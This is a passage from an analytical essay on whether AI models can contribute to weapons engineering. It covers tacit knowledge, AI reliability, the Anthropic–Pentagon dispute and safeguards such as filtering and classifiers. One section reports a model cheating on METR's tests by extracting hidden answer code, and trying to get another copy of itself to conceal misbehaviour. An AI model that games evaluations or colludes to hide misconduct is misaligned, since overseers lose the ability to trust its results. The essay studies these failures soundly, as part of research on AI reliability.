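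NNSA's announcement doesn't specify whether the AI was a language model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes that laboratory's share of the work as "AI-enabled payload optimization" along with modelling and simulation. The optimization could mean a program that tries many layouts and keeps the best one, which doesn't involve predicting words. Sandia's leaders on the project told SIGNAL Media, a defence news outlet, that they had used AI to design "different aspects" of the vehicle.

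The clearest statement comes from Brandon Williams, who now heads NNSA. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) writes that the program used to design Aires Tide was "a frontier commercial AI model" which the laboratories had licensed and run on classified computers. He doesn't name the model. Almost any model that fits this description would be a large language model or have one at its core, and OpenAI's o3 was already on Venado, one of the two supercomputers the project used, so a language model was very probably involved. Williams doesn't say which parts of the design the model was used for and which were done by engineers or with ordinary optimisation software.

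NNSA claims that developing Aires Tide was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Figures in the trade press give a smaller speed-up. 3Dnatives (2026) reports that the team took five months for a process that normally takes about two years, which is nearly five times as fast. Aerospace Testing International dates the work from October 2025 to March 2026, but it also reports a drop test of a half-scale version on 19 May. If the work ran from the start of October to that test, it took about seven and a half months, which is a little over three times as fast as the usual process. NNSA may be counting something else, such as manufacture alone. An October start would mean that the project began before the order that launched the Genesis Mission, although NNSA calls the project the first demonstration of the mission's platform.

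The laboratories changed several things at once, so AI can't be credited with the whole reduction, whatever its true size. Suppose that design took two of the five months, printing took two and testing took one. If the design would have taken eight months without AI, then AI saved six months. If the same engineers would have needed only three, then AI saved one month, and the printers and the simplicity of the project account for nearly all the rest. The published totals are consistent with both possibilities. A proof of concept may also go through fewer reviews than a vehicle intended for years of use, which would make it cheaper with or without AI.

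Williams draws much larger conclusions. He expects the Genesis platform to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. He argues that the ability to field specialised nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new ones of their own. He concedes that there is no "silver bullet" and that developing a thermonuclear warhead takes years.

Two drops are a small basis for those hopes. An object released at 32,000 feet would hit the ground at about 440 metres a second without air resistance, and more slowly with it, while long-range missile warheads travel at several thousand metres a second. The drops could show that the vehicle held together and recorded data, but not that it would survive the harshest conditions it is supposed to measure. A warhead is also far harder to develop than a vehicle for measuring heat and vibration. The result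 is a good reason to try the same method on the next test vehicle, but it is weak evidence that warheads could be developed faster.

Williams agrees with the careful sceptic that a random person could not tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and get anything useful back, partly, he writes, because of how the model's built-in restrictions are set up. At the laboratories, specialists chose the problem, supplied the data, ran the simulations and built the vehicle. The model may have understood the design very well, or it may have produced many suggestions from which the specialists kept the few good ones. A successful flight is consistent with both explanations, so one would also need to know how many suggestions the engineers rejected, and why.

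In the autumn of 1943, Vox recounts, the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman gave the same complex problem to a team of people with desk calculators and to a set of IBM punched-card machines at Los Alamos. The two sides were level for two days, then the people got tired and the machines pulled ahead. The laboratory accepted that the new system was better. Because both sides worked on the same problem, the contest measured what the machines added, though hardly anyone would say that the machines understood the calculation. A similar comparison would help show what AI adds to weapons development.

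A present-day version would give two similar groups of engineers the same design task, let only one group use the model, and have a third group judge the designs without knowing which group produced them. The weapons laboratories have the staff, computers and test ranges to do this. They have not reported such a trial in any of their announcements about Venado or Aires Tide.

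## How much weapons knowledge can be learned from text

The staff of a weapons laboratory know things that they have never written down. In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, made a detailed case that much of weapons engineering depends on such knowledge. If they are right, a model trained on text will lack that knowledge, however much text it is trained on.

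### Knowledge that can die out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that textbooks hold only part of what a nuclear weapons designer needs. The paper responds to the claim, often made, that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons because the physics is in textbooks all over the world. It calls the textbook part explicit knowledge, meaning information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy and send. The rest is tacit knowledge, which "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", according to the definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

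Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and children don't learn to ride from a list of instructions. Some scientific skills are like this too. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) point out that even someone with a lot of book knowledge who tries a delicate experiment from written instructions alone will fail at first and learn slowly, if at all.

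Tacit knowledge can disappear when the people who have it die without training successors. Later generations might work the skill out again, but they couldn't be sure it was the same one. Some archaeologists, for example, believe they have relearned how Stone Age people made flint tools, but they have no way to compare their technique with the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi think a long enough break in weapons work would leave nuclear weapons in a similar position. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also counts the erosion of tacit knowledge, along with the loss of materials and institutions, among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

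### The evidence from the laboratories

The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), relies on three kinds of evidence. One is the wartime history of Los Alamos. Much of the relevant physics was already known when the laboratory opened in 1943, and some physicists expected the rest to be easy. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought six people could probably solve the theoretical problems. An early plan for the whole laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to process material on site, but much of it came from practical engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

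The second kind of evidence is a series of interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories, all on unclassified matters. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines. They said these programs were approximations, and that it took judgement to know when to trust them. A prediction within 25% of the measured result of a nuclear test counted as pretty good, and sometimes a program gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

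The interviewees said a new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and learned mostly by working beside experienced colleagues. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up. The people who made the weapons also needed skills of their own, because the documents were never exact enough to guarantee an identical product.

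The older interviewees also remembered the three-year halt in US testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left, and the younger ones came to trust the computer programs completely. After the break, a test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons, and their confidence collapsed. The programs had preserved the explicit knowledge, but without tests the designers had no good way to find out where it was wrong.

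The third kind of evidence is how nuclear weapons spread. If documents contained nearly everything, a country with a good description of an existing weapon should have needed much less time than the country that invented it. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no such pattern:

| Programme | Start to first test | Written help from an earlier design | Contact with earlier designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None | None |
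| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description from a spy | None |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | A manual that former Los Alamos staff compiled from memory | Yes |
| France | 1955–1960 | None known | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Some legible papers that Soviet advisers had shredded | Very little, since the Soviet designers would hardly speak |

The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the American design and had to repeat much of the original work. The leader of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people and needed many times that number. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but none had seen everything, and they knew what the finished object should be like but not how to make it. Pakistan later reportedly received a detailed Chinese design and still needed several years.

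### How strong the evidence is

The dates in the table are limited evidence of how long weapons design takes, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, and the Soviet Union did so after a devastating war. A programme can be slow because it is short of money or uranium, even if its designers have all the knowledge they need. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, and they draw no conclusion about how long the design work alone would take.

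All the first tests in the table succeeded, which counts against the strongest version of their view. France and China had no real access to anyone else's designers, so a capable state can evidently develop the necessary skills itself. Livermore, the second American laboratory, could read Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests failed in 1953. It had deliberately tried something new, so these failures don't show that the documents were inadequate for copying an established design.

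The interviewees may also have been biased. Many wanted nuclear testing to continue, which gave them a reason to say that computers couldn't replace it. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the few who favoured a test ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. The laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim the programs were enough.

A more serious difficulty is that most of the designers had worked on highly refined weapons, and simpler ones may leave more room for error. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could make a crude weapon if it had the nuclear material. Edward Teller, who founded Livermore, called the idea of doing this secretly in a garage a myth. Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which emphasised how many kinds of expertise the group would need. MacKenzie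 and Spinardi find the later analysis more convincing but say they can't rule out Taylor's earlier claim.

They also grant that later programmes have advantages the first one lacked. People in these programmes know the task is possible, so they don't give up as easily. The programmes can also hire people who learned related skills in other industries and buy machines that do what skilled workers once did by hand. Iraq bought a lot of equipment and searched the published literature thoroughly, but it still had no weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991. International inspections later pointed to a shortage of skilled people. An Israeli air raid had also put Iraq's reactor out of action in 1981, so the shortage was not the only cause.

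Tacit knowledge probably slowed every programme that we know much about, but the evidence doesn't show that any particular piece of knowledge is impossible to write down.

### An argument that applies to every reader

According to the next-word argument, a model lacks knowledge because of how it produces sentences. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies however a model works, because no reader, not even a brilliant physicist, can learn from text a skill that nobody has written down. A sceptic who relies on their argument can accept that models calculate, contain accurate maps and even understand everything they have read.

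This makes it a much better argument than the slogan. Step 3 of the next-word argument is that nothing can contribute to weapons engineering without understanding. This argument replaces that step with the claim that some of the knowledge a weapon requires is missing from the written record, which historians can check. Its conclusion is narrower, though, because a model might still help with everything that people did write down, including most software, and it might help most where the user already has the craft skills.

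MacKenzie and Spinardi call tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines. Many AI programs of that time followed rules written by programmers, who could not write rules for a skill that no expert could describe. Current models are neural networks, which learn from practice and may be unable to describe what they have learned. In that sense, they have a great deal of tacit knowledge. Claude, for example, adds 36 and 59 by one method but describes another when asked how it did it.

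A machine may therefore be able to learn a tacit skill, but it needs practice at the right thing. The small model that learned to design amateur rockets by reinforcement learning made thousands of attempts, all in a simulator, so it acquired a feel for that simulator. The weapons designers who came to believe their programs completely between 1958 and 1961 were in much the same position.

The definition of tacit knowledge also covers two different kinds. A machinist may have a rule of thumb that she has never written down but could easily explain. She may also judge from the vibration in her hands that a cut is going wrong, which may be impossible to teach through description. The first kind stops being tacit once someone records it. Film and sensor readings might capture some of the second kind, and the novices in the biology laboratory trial rated YouTube above any single model. The limits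 of a text-trained model therefore depend partly on what people choose to record, and they would be different for a model trained on more than text.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The American government once tested how far new physicists could get in designing a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes the project, named for whichever country might be next to get the bomb. The laboratory at Livermore hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They worked on the design between May 1964 and April 1967, no more than two at a time, with some computing and technical support from the laboratory.

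The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's ...* (2003) reports that the government released part of the laboratory's summary in 1995, after the Archive, a research group in Washington, requested it. The Archive published more of the records in January 2025. According to the Archive, the conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. One participant called the work "truly a do-it-yourself project".

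This is good evidence that beginners can learn a lot about weapons design by reading, and some evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose interviewees thought that a new designer needed years beside an experienced one. But outsiders can't tell how good the "credible" design was, because nobody built or tested it and the government withheld the specific conclusions about how practical it was. The people who judged it also had experience that the beginners lacked, and a real Nth country would have had no such experts to tell it whether its design was any good.

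In Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that a country could have had much confidence in such a design. His hunch is that this might have been different with three more advanced physicists who had relevant experience. He also stresses that the experiment's physicists did not build a bomb in any sense of the word.

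A decade later, in 1976, the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips also designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, according to *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). Phillips described himself as a below-average physics student. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention reports of "roughly feasible" designs by undergraduates at Princeton and MIT, and by scientists waiting for their security clearance.

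The government's decision to classify Phillips's paper shows that officials thought it might be useful to somebody. It doesn't show that the design would have worked, since officials may also classify a flawed design as a precaution.

### From a paper design to a weapon

These cases matter for language models mainly because they show what people managed without them. A model that helped someone repeat the Nth Country Experiment would save part of the three years it took, but it would not enable something that was previously impossible.

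A country also needs much more than a finished design. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a country needs besides the will to have nuclear weapons. It includes nuclear material, scientists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, money, a site for building and testing, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. A model might do some of the specialists' work, but it can't replace a processing plant. The National Security Archive describes access to nuclear material as the most significant barrier.

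How much a better design helps depends on the other stages. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of producing a good design, a 10% chance of getting the material and a 20% chance of building the weapon correctly, and that these chances are independent. Its chance of success is 1%. If a model made a good design certain, that chance would double to 2%, an increase of one percentage point. The same help could matter much more to a state that already has the material and the workshops.

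Weapons that need no rare material are different. A small drone uses parts that many people can buy, and much of the difficulty is in its software. So the history of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how much protection tacit knowledge gives in general. That protection is probably greatest where manufacturing is hardest.

### What experts say about models

Some experts doubt that a commercial model can offer much weapons knowledge, even in written form. In *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, the journalist Matthew Gault (2025) describes a program that Anthropic uses to detect dangerous nuclear questions. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the company's promise security theatre. In her view, a large language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to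 nuclear secrets, the program has nothing to protect.

Like MacKenzie and Spinardi, Khlaaf bases her argument on the text a model was trained on, so it applies equally well however the model produces sentences. The argument also holds up better over time than most judgements of AI from 2025, because a model doesn't gain access to secrets by getting better at software. It is consistent with Brandon Williams's remark that a random person would get nothing useful from a model. It wouldn't apply to a model that a laboratory connects to its own classified records.

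But Khlaaf's argument also seems to imply that the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment should have failed. They had no access to secrets either, and the laboratory still judged their design credible. Even if she is right that a model is limited by its data, that data would include the kind of public literature the physicists used. She would also have to show that a model can't reason from this literature as they did, and her point about access doesn't support that claim.

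Outsiders can't easily test such a claim, because the people who know the right answers may not be willing or able to reveal them. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* cites this sensitivity as a reason it is hard for a private company to assess the risk alone, and says that NNSA has been assessing the company's models for that risk. NNSA's participation shows that it considers the question worth asking, but isn't evidence that the models are dangerous.

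If a historian asks a public chatbot for a diagram and gets an absurd one, that shows the chatbot draws badly. It is little evidence of how well the same model would write a long analysis, and even less of what a later model could do. A plausible answer is also hard to interpret, because a fluent mistake may look right to anyone without a security clearance.

### Facts that no document states

Khlaaf's argument also assumes that a model can't know a secret that wasn't in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested a harmless version of this assumption by checking whether a model could piece together a fact from hints scattered across many training documents, none of which stated it.

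In one of the five tasks, the researchers further trained a model on texts that contained only the distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. Afterwards the model could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. No single distance identifies the city, but several together do. If the city is about 340 kilometres from London, it could be anywhere on a circle around London. A second distance, 1,050 kilometres from Madrid, leaves at most two points, and a third, 880 kilometres from Berlin, shows which one is right.

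In another task, the model saw only the results of individual coin flips and could then say whether the coin was biased. One flip is almost no evidence. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, a single head is only 1.4 times as likely with that coin as with a fair one, but 70 heads in 100 flips are about 3,700 times as likely. In a third task, the model saw pairs of input and output numbers and could then state the rule connecting them and run it backwards. If the pairs were 2 and 7, 5 and 16, and so on, it would have to find "multiply by three and add one" and work out that an output of 31 comes from an input of 10.

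The models did this even though the question included none of the hints and they did not write out their reasoning first. They must have combined the hints during training, or pieced together what they retained of them while answering. Either way, they stated something that was not in any of the new texts. This refutes the claim that a model can only repeat what it has read, at least in the ordinary sense of "repeat".

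The method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated facts. The model already knew about Paris, so it only had to recognise that the unnamed city was Paris. Discovering something that no public document describes would be harder. The extra training also contained only hints, whereas real hints about a secret would be scattered among enormous amounts of unrelated text, some of it wrong.

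The models in this experiment are now old. In the DiscoverPhysics tests of May 2026, newer models also reached conclusions that nobody had written down for them, and the best one worked out the laws of about half of the invented worlds. But those models ran experiments and could see the results, so the tests don't confirm that newer models are better at combining hints during training.

People do this too, including with nuclear weapons. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's conjectures about how the hydrogen bomb works. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the government went to court to stop publication and eventually failed, and that its attempt confirmed some of his guesses. Without that reaction, readers would have had more trouble telling which conjectures were right. A model that infers a secret from public hints would leave its user with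 the same problem, and would probably also produce several wrong inferences that sound just as plausible.

Inference of this kind weakens an argument based on secrecy more than one based on tacit knowledge. A secret fact has consequences, some of which may appear in public documents. A craft skill may also leave traces. If a machinist recorded the measurements of every part she rejected, a model that read thousands of her reports might work out her standard, even if she couldn't have stated it herself. If she threw the parts away without recording anything, the model would have no data from which to infer it.

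## What the dispute implies for trusting models with military knowledge

An engineer deciding whether to rely on a model's plausible answer needs to know how often the model is wrong and who would notice an error. The company that runs the model needs to know how much the answer would help someone with bad intentions in order to decide whether the model should have given it.

### What it takes to rely on a model

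Engineers already rely on colleagues and programs that make mistakes, so a model doesn't have to be perfect. But they need to know roughly how often it fails at the work they would use it for. They also need checks that catch most of the failures, tests on real hardware, and a person who is responsible for the result.

Establishing a low error rate takes many tests. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. A model that gives a hundred perfect answers could therefore still have an error rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake, and all of them may have to be repeated for a new version of the model.

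The tests also have to resemble the real work. In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, Claude Opus 5 struck the target vehicle 80% of the time in the easiest setting, but only 47% when the vehicle was moving and 8% in a setting where the vehicle's colours stood out less.

Checking helps most when the checker doesn't share the model's mistakes. Suppose 5% of a model's calculations are wrong and a reviewer misses one error in ten, whatever its cause. Then 0.5% of all the calculations are wrong and go unnoticed. Now suppose half of the errors come from a false belief that the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so unnoticed errors rise to 2.75% of all the calculations, more than five times as many. Having one copy of a model review another's work, as the Yemen group did, has this weakness. A colleague who uses a different method is likely to share fewer of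 the model's false beliefs.

When the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin warned in Scientific American against treating AI as an oracle, he was thinking mainly of people judging whether a nuclear attack was under way. In his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he argues that bad inputs often produce bad outputs, and that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against some ground truth. This applies to engineering too, where testing a prediction about a beam means loading the beam until it bends or breaks.

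Lin's best example is a false alarm in November 1979, when someone accidentally loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin concludes that an AI combining data from all the sensors would almost certainly have reported an attack. Finding the mistake required information that didn't come from the sensors, just as finding a wrong figure for steel requires a measurement made outside the simulation.

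A human signature at the end doesn't solve this problem. Lin describes an automated chain that processes warning data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader formally makes the decision but has no other information to base it on. People also tend to defer too much to computers, which psychologists call automation bias. A chief engineer who signs a stress report that a model calculated, checked and summarised is in much the same position. To be responsible in more than name, the engineer needs some independent information, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse.

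Engineers usually have more time to check an AI's work than operators do in battle. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that operators can hardly review hundreds of AI-selected targets for errors in a short time, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. An engineer, by contrast, can spend a week on one calculation and then have someone build a prototype.

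Lin considers a use of AI less risky when little is at stake, companies already pursue it commercially, people have time to review the output and there are clear criteria for judging it. Lin also sees less risk when people can isolate a failed system and limit the damage. By these standards, a model could reasonably draft a test plan for an experienced engineer to correct, but letting it set the final safety margin of a part that nobody will test would be much riskier.

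Lin also makes claims about machine learning that resemble the next-word argument. He writes that it is statistics at root, that without other techniques it can't explain why a conclusion holds, and that people generally can't understand how an advanced system reaches its conclusions. The last claim is a little too strong, since researchers have traced how Claude breaks a line of text and how a small model navigates Manhattan. But nobody has done the same for the long calculations that engineers want to delegate, so his advice to test the output holds even if he underestimates what goes on inside the models.

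### When a model passes by cheating

A test result can also mislead when a model finds a way to pass without doing the task. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

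The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester excludes those tasks, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The differences were much larger for Sol, partly because an estimate of a long time horizon depends on a few long tasks, and excluding the cheating left no data for several of them. METR regards none of the three estimates for Sol as robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge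 that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

The best count depends on the decision. Someone who wants to rely on the model's work should count cheating as failure, because they need the actual task done. That count may be too low for someone who wants to know how dangerous the model could be, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding a flaw in a test takes some skill.

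Cheating of this kind could cause trouble in engineering. Suppose an employer asks a model to write a program that calculates how far bridges sag, then tests the program on ten bridges with known answers. If the model finds the file of answers, it can write a program that gets all ten right and returns nonsense for an eleventh. To guard against this, the employer can keep the test cases on a computer the model can't reach and change them each time. Checking the program against measurements of a real bridge is better still, because there is no answer file for the model to find.

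METR also reports that OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is a further reason not to use one copy of a model as the only check on another. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents. But it warns that if later models misbehave less in tests, they may just have become better at avoiding detection.

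The evaluation was only partly independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and autonomous weapons

In early 2026, reliability became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

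Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained soldiers. According to Amodei, Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department did not accept the offer.

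Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the US military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). He was objecting to a company deciding how the military uses its tools, and someone could share that objection while agreeing with Amodei about the error rates. Michael gave a similar reason in November for still regarding Anthropic as a risk, complaining in a CNBC interview that the company's terms forbid "weapons development" and battlefield management, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei's statement had named neither as an exception.

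Michael has also argued that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to IBTimes UK. This is a more relevant reply to concerns about reliability, because waiting for a better system can also lead to deaths. But a commander can't weigh the harm from delay against the harm from errors without knowing how common the errors are. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, has questioned whether rapid deployment is compromising rigorous testing.

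Amodei gave no error rate for Claude in an autonomous weapon either. His claim is more credible than most claims companies make about their own products, since it could only reduce Anthropic's sales to the military. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in October over its military work, also calls current models "not robust enough" for military and classified settings, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. He adds that Google has little ability to track how the military uses its systems. If so, Google may not hear about many of their failures, which would make it hard to measure an error rate.

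A model could be good enough to write control software for a drone and still be far too unreliable to choose targets during a battle, so the case against fully autonomous weapons doesn't automatically apply to engineering. Engineers can test the software thousands of times, fix its faults and then leave it unchanged. A model that chooses targets produces a new answer each time, often in circumstances that no tester thought of, and nobody can correct it before it acts.

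The courts have ruled on other questions. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, allowing it to bar its contractors from using Claude. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

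*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that two of the three appeals judges accepted the government's finding that Anthropic could manipulate the software. The company trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. An army has reason to care whether its supplier can change a tool, and an update could also make the measured error rate out of date. But this worry differs from Amodei's, and the ruling doesn't establish how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

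Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Other suppliers have similar written limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google's agreement allows any lawful government purpose but restricts autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. The effect of these limits depends largely on what "appropriate" means and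 on whether anyone outside the military can find out what happens on a classified network.

### Limiting what a model knows and tells

Whether a model should hold or give out weapons knowledge is a separate question from whether soldiers can trust it. Developers can limit what a model knows or gives out in several ways, each of which acts at a different point.

In data filtering, developers remove documents on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never reads them. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering dangerous biology out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models knew much less about that subject than models trained on unfiltered text, and did about as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through further training on up to 300 million tokens.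 But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt.

Filtering therefore offers less protection when a model can search the internet. It is also likely to work better for narrow subjects than for conventional weapons. The software that steadies a military drone in the wind is a lot like the software in a drone that inspects bridges, so filtering out all of it would leave a model with little knowledge of aircraft. A model might also infer some of the missing facts from documents that the filter left in, as in the experiment with the unnamed city.

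Refusal training comes later, during post-training. Developers show the model examples of requests to decline, or reward it for declining them, while rewarding it for answering harmless questions on similar subjects. The model usually keeps the knowledge but learns not to give it out. If anyone can download the model, users can train it further and may undo the refusals. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can prevent this and add other safeguards.

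One of these is a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic built one for nuclear weapons with NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could read without access to classified information. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that the classifier was running on a limited share of Claude's traffic.

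In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been concerning, because missing 5.2% of that share gives an overall error rate of 3.8%. In real traffic, almost all conversations are harmless, so false alarms matter much more. If a million conversations mention nuclear subjects and 100 of them are concerning, a classifier that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten of its flags will be right.

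The test was too small to rule out a false alarm rate of that size, or a much higher one. If it had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero mistakes in 80 tries is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. Anthropic found false alarms in real use, when the classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. That is better evidence than its results on artificial prompts, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the employees' prompts it missed.

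Outsiders can't easily judge how good the classifier is. Anthropic has offered to share its approach with other AI companies, but its announcement doesn't include the warning signs or the test prompts, and the two organisations that checked the results had also built the system. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Claude has no secrets to protect. Even if she is wrong, a high score on private prompts doesn't prove that the system reduces the risk.

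Anthropic has since added classifiers for conventional weapons and surveillance. Their task is probably harder, because a student building a rocket asks many of the same questions as someone building a missile. Even a person reading the conversation may not be able to tell which one the user is building. A classifier strict enough to stop most weapons work will also block some students.

Developers can also restrict who uses a model. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. It planned to make the model generally available within weeks, so the restriction mostly delayed wider access. A company can keep a model restricted for longer, or check who its customers are before giving them more access. These restrictions don't work for a model that is free to download, such as Kimi K3,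 which could already do some of Anthropic's drone tasks.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The United States has an unusual secrecy rule for nuclear weapons. Government information usually becomes secret only when an official classifies it. But under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons are restricted unless the government declassifies them. The Act makes no exception for ideas that a private person worked out without seeing any secret document, so people call such information "born secret".

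The courts have never fully settled how far the government can enforce this rule against private citizens. The case over whether *The Progressive* could publish its article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but it ended before an appeals court ruled on it.

It is even less clear how the rule applies to a language model. Suppose a model combines public facts into a correct statement about weapons design that the government has never released. The statement seems to fit the definition, but the law assumes that a person communicates the information. That person might be the user who asked for it or someone at the company that runs the model, or there might be no such person until the user passes it on. The criminal penalties also depend on what the person intended or had reason to believe, and the company may not know that the model produced the statement.

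The rule is also one reason companies find it hard to test their models for dangerous nuclear abilities. According to *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026), Google DeepMind was looking for nuclear experts to work within these limits in October 2026. The advertisement asked for applicants with a doctorate in a field such as nuclear engineering, or equivalent experience, who had also worked with a US government laboratory. Ideally, they would also be able to test models on unclassified science that resembles weapons work.

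Such substitute questions are a sensible way around the secrecy rule, but a model could do well on them and still lack something that weapons work requires, or do poorly on them and still have what it requires. Someone who knows both subjects would have to judge how similar they are.

### Which decisions depend on understanding

The argument about next-word prediction is mostly about whether models understand, but many of these decisions depend on whether their output is useful. In the table below, "understands" has the functional sense:

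| | The output is useful | The output is not useful |
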